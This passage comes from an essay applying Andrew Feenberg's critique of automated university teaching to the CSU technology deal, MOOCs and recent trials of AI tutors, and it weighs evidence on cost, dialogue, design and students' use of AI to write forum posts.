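The dispute reached Feenberg's campus, San Diego State, in 1997. The campus belonged to the California State University system (CSU), which wanted new networks on its 22 campuses but could not get the money from the state legislature. CSU negotiated a partnership called the California Educational Technology Initiative (CETI) with Microsoft, Fujitsu, Hughes and the telephone company GTE. (Feenberg's 1999 account mistakenly lists MCI instead of GTE.) According to the Los Angeles Times' editorial *Sunshine for Cal State Deal*, the companies would lend $300 million and in return become CSU's exclusive suppliers of computer goods and services for ten years.

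Michael Mahoney, a CSU administrator, gave librarians a list of the companies' other aims, which their association published in CARL's *Partnerships with Private Industry*. The companies hoped to sell telephone and internet service, put advertisements on CSU websites, market products with CSU's endorsement and develop educational content for distance learning. The list suggests that teachers had some grounds for fearing that distance learning would eliminate jobs, a fear the editorial called "wrongheaded".

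When the new chancellor, Charles Reed, visited San Diego, Feenberg asked him what model of teaching had guided the plan. "We've got the engineering plan," Reed answered, and said the faculty could work out what to do with it. Feenberg thought this was like building a house before asking who would live in it. A design may be open at the start, but once a university has spent $300 million on equipment, it limits what teachers can do.

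Students at Humboldt State replaced a campus sign with one reading "Microsoft University", though Microsoft's share of the deal was never more than 5 percent. By January 1998 the protests had stalled the agreement, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will Technology Commercialize Higher Learning?* Microsoft and Hughes withdrew in April, and CSU and GTE abandoned it in June.

Hamilton and Feenberg write that the demonstrations and faculty resolutions "blocked" the project. Reed told the Los Angeles Times, in *CSU, High-Tech Firms Drop Plan for Consortium*, that there was too much debt and too little projected revenue, and GTE's spokesman said the decision was "not political at all". CSUN's official statement, *CETI Negotiations Discontinued* (1998), also blamed the financial plan. The two explanations may overlap, since a scheme that relied on selling things to students would have become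 a worse investment once students were angry. The protesters certainly delayed the project, but their part in its final collapse is a guess, so the episode supports Feenberg's case for faculty influence less than "blocked" implies.

### Noble, and the professors' own interest

Feenberg was meanwhile arguing with people on his own side of the CETI dispute. The best known was David Noble, a historian whose *Digital Diploma Mills* (1998) described the automation of universities as coercive and commercial. Feenberg debated him in public several times. He agreed with much of what Noble said about money but thought Noble and his allies had confused the network with one of its uses. When colleagues who had read such attacks blamed Feenberg for an assault on their profession, he told them, "I lost control of my idea long ago."

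Hamilton and Feenberg accuse both camps of determinism, the belief that a technology brings about fixed social changes. The charge fits the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted in 1997 that traditional universities would become "wastelands". It fits Noble less well. He called technology "but a vehicle and a disarming disguise", which suggests that he saw commercial interests as the cause of the changes. He defined automation as the distribution of online course material without the professors who developed it, which Feenberg also opposed. The two disagreed mainly about whether teachers could still take over the technology for their own purposes, and Feenberg was more hopeful.

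Not all the reformers agreed with Drucker. According to a report from EDUCAUSE, an association for university computing, electronic learning would suit many students but not all, and would not entirely replace face-to-face teaching.

Feenberg proposed giving teachers and students a say before anyone bought the equipment. San Diego State's faculty senate adopted a similar policy on distance education, which required the university to judge new technology by its usual teaching standards and to let faculty committees examine deals with outside suppliers.

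Professors have a personal stake in whether teaching is automated. Farrington (2000), the president of Lehigh University, remarked that educators criticised online courses "with some degree of self-interest in mind". Feenberg admits that some of the resistance was simply fear of change, and in the 2015 interview he urged teachers to protect their own jobs as well as the children they teach. This self-interest is a reason not to let professors decide alone, but it doesn't justify excluding them, since the companies selling the systems had interests too. The people with most to gain from a cheap course, such as parents who work in the evenings, are seldom on a faculty senate, and Feenberg himself blamed professors for having neglected returning adult students.

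### The next round

In 1999 Feenberg wrote that automation had failed so often that there was little reason to take it seriously "on this, the nth round." He had in mind educational television and computer-assisted instruction. His new evidence was Western Governors University, an online institution that had spent $9.5 million but enrolled only 10 students in its first weeks. Those enrolments were a poor guide to its future, as it grew into one of the largest universities in the United States. It has separate staff to mentor students, teach them and mark their work. Since people still do all three jobs, it has not automated teaching, but it suggests that a university can divide up the professor's job and survive.

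Massive open online courses (MOOCs) were a better test. They offered recorded lectures and regular assessment, usually for free, to tens of thousands of students at a time. This was close to the plan Feenberg had described, including the star professors. The New Yorker's *Annals of Higher Education* (2013) noted that many people thought MOOCs were the future of American higher education, and that the "vast majority of enrollees" stopped showing up.

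High dropout rates can make an online course more expensive than a classroom for each student who finishes. With the same invented costs as before, if 50,000 people enrol but only 5 percent finish, the college spends $1.5 million on 2,500 finishers, or $600 each. Teaching them in classes of 20 would cost $400 each if everyone finished. At that completion rate, the online course needs 100,000 enrolments to break even. Counting only finishers is harsh, because the course is free to join and some people only want to watch three lectures, but a college that means to replace its own classes has to count how many students earn degrees.

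Colleges that tried to use MOOCs in this way ran into problems. Philosophers at San José State University, another CSU campus, wrote an open letter of protest to Michael Sandel, a Harvard professor with a well-known MOOC on justice. EDUCAUSE Review's *Five Myths about MOOCs* (2013) treats the letter as part of a "Great Backlash". The Canadian Historical Association's *MASSIVE Open Online Courses* cites reports that San José State suspended its project with the MOOC company Udacity in July 2013, and that no students accepted one university's offer of credit for a MOOC.

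Feenberg called MOOCs "the latest fad" in 2015 and automated education "an abomination". In *The Online Education Controversy and the Future of the University* (2017), he argued that educational technology had served university reform more as rhetoric than through its achievements. He was right that MOOCs would not replace the campus, but his forecast did not account for the many people without a professor who got free lectures from them.

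Repeated failures to automate teaching do not guarantee another one unless they share a cause. Television courses, programmed lessons and MOOCs all relied on material prepared in advance, so students could seldom get answers to questions the makers had not foreseen, except perhaps from other students.

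## What AI tutors change in the argument

An AI tutor uses a language model to explain material, ask a student questions and give feedback in conversation. It can therefore respond to questions that its makers never foresaw, which television courses, programmed lessons and MOOCs could not do.

Feenberg did not expect machines to get this far. In 1999 he wrote that the internet could offer "crude imitations" of a teacher's work, such as lists of frequently asked questions. He mentioned "intelligent agents" that would adapt a program to how a student learns. He also noted that, "incredibly enough", it might be possible to grade essays automatically, as Peter Foltz and Thomas Landauer claimed to do with a statistical technique. By 2015 he was more dismissive. In an interview he and Jandrić co-authored, he said that the field of AI was built around "basically fictional promises that will never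 be fulfilled."

Feenberg was wrong. Even Sparrow and Flenady, two philosophers who want to keep AI out of university teaching, accept in *Bullshit universities* (2025) that ChatGPT writes as good an essay as most undergraduates. AI tutors have since matched expert human tutors in a large trial.

Feenberg does not appear to have published anything on language models, so other people have had to apply his ideas to them. An interview in *Technology, culture and critical theory* (Feenberg and McCarthy, 2023), which came out about six months after ChatGPT, covers climate change, Japan and conspiracy theories but not AI. AI tutors bear on four of his claims: that machines cannot sustain a dialogue, that real interaction needs a paid teacher each time a course runs, that managers and vendors choose the design, and that being taught by people is part of growing up.

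### Dialogue without a teacher

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, is the most direct test of whether a machine can replace a tutor. It studied 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, working on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Participants took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, and later a second test with new questions. In between, some had an hour of tutoring, either with a human on a video call or by typing to one of 13 AI tutors, while a control group watched unrelated videos. Nobody checked the AI tutors' messages, and the researchers gave the models little guidance.

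Students with AI tutors gained about six percentage points more than the control group, or one and a half to two extra correct answers. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors. The plausible range for that difference, from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better, was within the margin of about four points that the researchers counted as equivalent. The results for mathematics alone also met this standard, but those for verbal reasoning did not.

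The students took the second test straight away, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. No group simply practised alone, so practice may account for some of the gain. The test of equivalence had very few degrees of freedom (1.59), which probably means a handful of people gave most of the human lessons. If so, the result depends heavily on how well those few people taught.

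*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system responded to students' mistakes either by explaining them or by asking questions to guide the students to the correction. Students in the second group corrected 64 percent of their errors themselves. They later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the first group on questions like the ones they had practised, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Their sessions took nearly twice as long, which may explain part of the benefit. Still, the experiment supports Feenberg's view that dialogue teaches better than explanation, but it undermines his view that dialogue needs a teacher.

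Sparrow and Flenady would deny that this is dialogue. They argue that telling someone something is an act for which the speaker can be held responsible, and a machine cannot take responsibility. They borrow an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which a small child announces that the house is on fire and then sits down to play with a teddy bear. We would conclude that she does not know what "fire" means, because knowing it includes being inclined to run. Machines cannot act on their words either, so Sparrow and Flenady call AI output strictly meaningless, though they accept that a reliable system can give people good grounds for a belief.

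This objection matters most when a student has to take somebody's word for something. A student whose tutor has led her to the mistake in her algebra can check the step herself. An AI tutor is a poorer partner in an ethics seminar, where she may want to know what the other person really believes and would be willing to do about it. But Plato's complaint that written words cannot answer questions no longer applies to machines.

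### What a lesson costs

Feenberg's claim that real interaction needs a paid teacher every time no longer holds for tutoring on a standard exam. The cheapest AI tutor in StudentBench, Gemma 4 31B, passed an individual test of equivalence with the human tutors and cost about seven cents a session, including the lesson plan and practice problems. Northcutt and colleagues compare this with $75, one published hourly rate for a human tutor. Forty sessions with Gemma would cost $2.68, while the taught course in the earlier example costs $400 a student. The $2.68 leaves out software, support and supervision, but a college could spend about $397 a student on those before the total reached $400.

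The main argument for AI tutors is that few families can pay $75 an hour for a human one. A program is also available at any hour and can correct the same mistake any number of times. The best-known advocate is Salman Khan, who founded the free teaching site Khan Academy after tutoring his cousins in mathematics. Khan Academy now has an AI tutor called Khanmigo. In *Con Academy*, a hostile review of Khan's book on the subject, Bilbro (2025) reports that Khan agrees with OpenAI's president that language models will bring "the biggest benefit to education we've had in history."

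Bilbro replies that students need a person to make them do the work. Khan cites a study in which pupils who used Khan Academy for at least 30 minutes a week made unusually good progress, but Bilbro points out that only 18,009 of the 329,957 pupils, about 5 percent, used it that much. Those figures concern the older site rather than an AI tutor, but motivation matters with AI too. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, which combines 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, gives an average benefit of 0.86 standard deviations for students who were good at managing their own study and 0.28 for those who were not. Hiltz saw a similar divide in the online classes of the 1980s. Because the weaker group still benefited, the divide is a reason to give those students more human help while keeping the tutor.

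A physics trial at Harvard shows how a teacher's work can be reused without the teacher. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in which students solved problems together and an instructor gave feedback. The 194 undergraduates studied surface tension and fluid flow over two weeks, switching methods between topics. They learned significantly more in less time with the AI tutor, and an earlier version of the paper reported more than twice the learning gain. The trial compared the AI tutor with an instructor who had to divide his attention among a whole class, not with a private tutor.

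According to KQED, Kestin gave the AI tutor the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, and he does not think AI should replace professors. But an administrator could conclude otherwise, since an expert supplied the content once and software handled the daily exchange with students. This is very close to the plan Feenberg attacked in 1999, though the evidence for it is now much better.

### Keeping a teacher in charge

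Feenberg objected to replacing teachers, not to giving them better tools, so a system that drafts messages for a human tutor ought to be more acceptable to him. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and the teaching company Eedi tested such a system with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When they got a mathematics question wrong, 91 pupils received a written hint and the other 74 entered a typed tutoring session. Each session was randomly assigned either to a human tutor or to the LearnLM model, with an expert tutor approving, editing or replacing each of the model's drafts before the pupil saw it.

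| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were far better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake. The supervised model had its largest advantage over human tutors on the next unit, 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Pupils also moved between the two kinds of session, so the trial could not measure the effect of spending months with either one.

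The tutors approved about three quarters of the 3,617 drafts without any change, and a later review found only five factual errors. Most of their edits changed the pace or tone rather than the mathematics. About 44 percent adjusted the pace, usually because the tutor noticed that a pupil had lost patience while LearnLM kept asking questions. One tutor described children who had the right answer and wanted to know, "Can I go now?" Another 20 percent changed the tone, for instance to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before, because the model had no record of earlier sessions.

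Sparrow and Flenady doubt that such arrangements last. They argue that people stop checking a machine that is usually right, and that employers stop paying for work that a machine does more cheaply. They call the AI "helper" a "Trojan Horse" for full automation. Over seven weeks, the tutors kept checking the drafts and changed a quarter of them. The economic argument is stronger. When the team asked the tutors to choose the model's most useful feature, 82 percent chose help with supporting several students at once, which would appeal to a manager with a tight budget. A school that counted only factual errors might decide that five in 3,617 did not justify the tutors' wages, and it would then lose their judgement about when to stop.

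### Who designs the tutor

The best evidence that design matters comes from a high school in Turkey. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and the third had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld answers. Knowledge at Wharton reports that teachers contributed to this version.

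During practice, the ordinary chat raised scores by 48 percent and the hinting version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. The hinting version largely removed this harm but produced no gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put its effect on the exam at −0.01 standard deviations.

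Both AI groups used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how one version was set up. This is good evidence for Feenberg's underdetermination thesis. But withholding help is not always better. Contractor and Reyes also describe a trial in which 334 university students in Berlin studied economics with a tutor based on their textbook. Those who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI than those who had only the book. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes first gained 0.13, too little to rule out chance.

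Feenberg said in 2015 that software companies were "in control of the process" and that nobody in power cared what teachers thought. That is now only partly true, because a professor can design an AI tutor without a team of programmers. Kestin designed one for physics, and *A Faculty-Constructed AI Tutor for Personalized Learning and Remediation* (Malhotra, 2026) describes another for a pharmacy course with 34 students. A quiz on six areas of immunology identified each student's weak points and triggered AI lessons on them. Malhotra ran the tutor on course and testing software the college already used.

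But these teachers build on models that companies have trained. In StudentBench, Northcutt and colleagues checked whether tutors did things like ask students for an explanation or leave them room to try. The AI tutors clustered by developer, with no overlap between companies, even though all had similar instructions. The measure was crude, but it suggests that a company's training gives its models a style of teaching before any teacher writes a prompt. This is close to what Feenberg meant by a technical code. Companies can also change the model a teacher has built on. Google has already merged LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models.

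Rust (2021) applied Feenberg's theory to school software in *Code the Code*, before ChatGPT appeared. Rust argued that the theory needed updating because companies now made money by collecting data on pupils as well as by selling them courses. Rust cites a Pearson executive who wanted a "Netflix of education", a single worldwide platform that would use such data to choose each pupil's material. Rust's remedies include platforms that their users own collectively. AI tutors make the worry about data collection more pressing, since a pupil may type in everything she doesn't understand.

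Feenberg's simpler remedy in 2015 was to ask teachers what they needed, offer them products and see which ones they took up. By 2023 he expected the public to influence technology mostly after it had been introduced, through protests and lawsuits. Trials are another way to influence it, because they let teachers who did not design a product at least find out whether it works. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes practitioner-led randomised trials that compare Medly, a commercial AI tutor for school science, with pupils' usual revision.

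### Growing up among people

In the 2015 interview, Feenberg said that children should have a right to human teachers instead of being "drilled by machines." "Drilled" is a poor description of AI tutors that prompt students to explain their answers. The right is harder to dismiss, because children could still have it even if AI tutors raised their test scores. The trials provide little evidence either way, since they measured what students could do after an hour or on the next unit, and none followed a child for years.

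Sparrow and Flenady give reasons to think that something would be lost. A good teacher shows students what it is like to care about a subject. Classmates become friends and later colleagues, and students learn to speak in public and take criticism. They also find out that their opinions count, because other people treat them as worth answering. If machines did the marking, a student might well ask, "if nobody takes my work seriously, why should I do so?"

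Some of their claims about what machines cannot teach are too strong, such as the claim that nobody can learn to carry out surgery from an AI. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. In this review, experts rated trainees taught by AI slightly higher than trainees taught by experts. The reviewers had low certainty in this result, the AI group reported more distracting mental effort, and skill on a simulator may not carry over to patients. But beginners can evidently learn some manual skill from a machine.

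The hardest case is a student who has no teacher. Sparrow and Flenady call it an "open—and difficult—ethical question" whether to offer poor students an inferior education when the alternative is none. They suggest free textbooks, local investment and correspondence courses instead. Local investment would provide teachers if somebody funded it, but a student alone with a textbook still has no teacher, role model or classmates. They reply that a book at least has an author who stands behind the words. That is a real difference, but the author can't help a student who gets stuck, and a student can use an AI tutor to read the book, as those in Berlin did.

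### Who wrote the post?

Language models also create a problem for Feenberg's own alternative, the online seminar, which depended on each message coming from somebody who had read the others. A language model can now produce, in seconds, the kind of restatement that he and Xin took as evidence of understanding. The moderator may then be encouraging a program instead of a student, and a student anxious for a reply may get one that tells her nothing about what her classmates thought.

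WBSI's executives had little reason to fake their messages, since the school gave no grades and they had come for the conversation. Students who must post twice a week for marks do have a reason. The rules on AI use are also often vague. *The New Calculator?* (2025) describes students who use AI under unclear university guidelines and get inconsistent messages from their teachers, while the institutions fixate on plagiarism. The study is about AI use in general, but forum posts are an obvious task to give to AI because they are short, routine and easy to paste.

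Many teachers turn to detection software. Bilbro ran a paragraph of Khan's book through one detector, Copyleaks, which rated it 100 percent AI-generated. Such a rating does not prove who wrote a text, and it cannot distinguish a student who skipped the reading from one who did it and wanted help with her English. Sparrow and Flenady think even the second student may lose something, because people often discover what they think by choosing their words. They also warn that teachers who use AI to design classes and assess work will struggle to explain why students should not use it to write. A moderator could now have a model draft the weaving comment, the summary that TextWeaver was meant to make easier, and if students did the same with their posts, the seminar could continue for a month without anyone taking part.

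Feenberg's theory suggests some better responses. A teacher could stop giving marks for the number of posts, which would remove the main reason to fake them. Students could meet before they start writing, as WBSI's did, so that they have real people in mind. Or the teacher could ask each student to defend one post in a five-minute conversation. For a class of 20, each round would take 100 minutes, and every student would have to schedule a time with the teacher, which online students had hoped to avoid.
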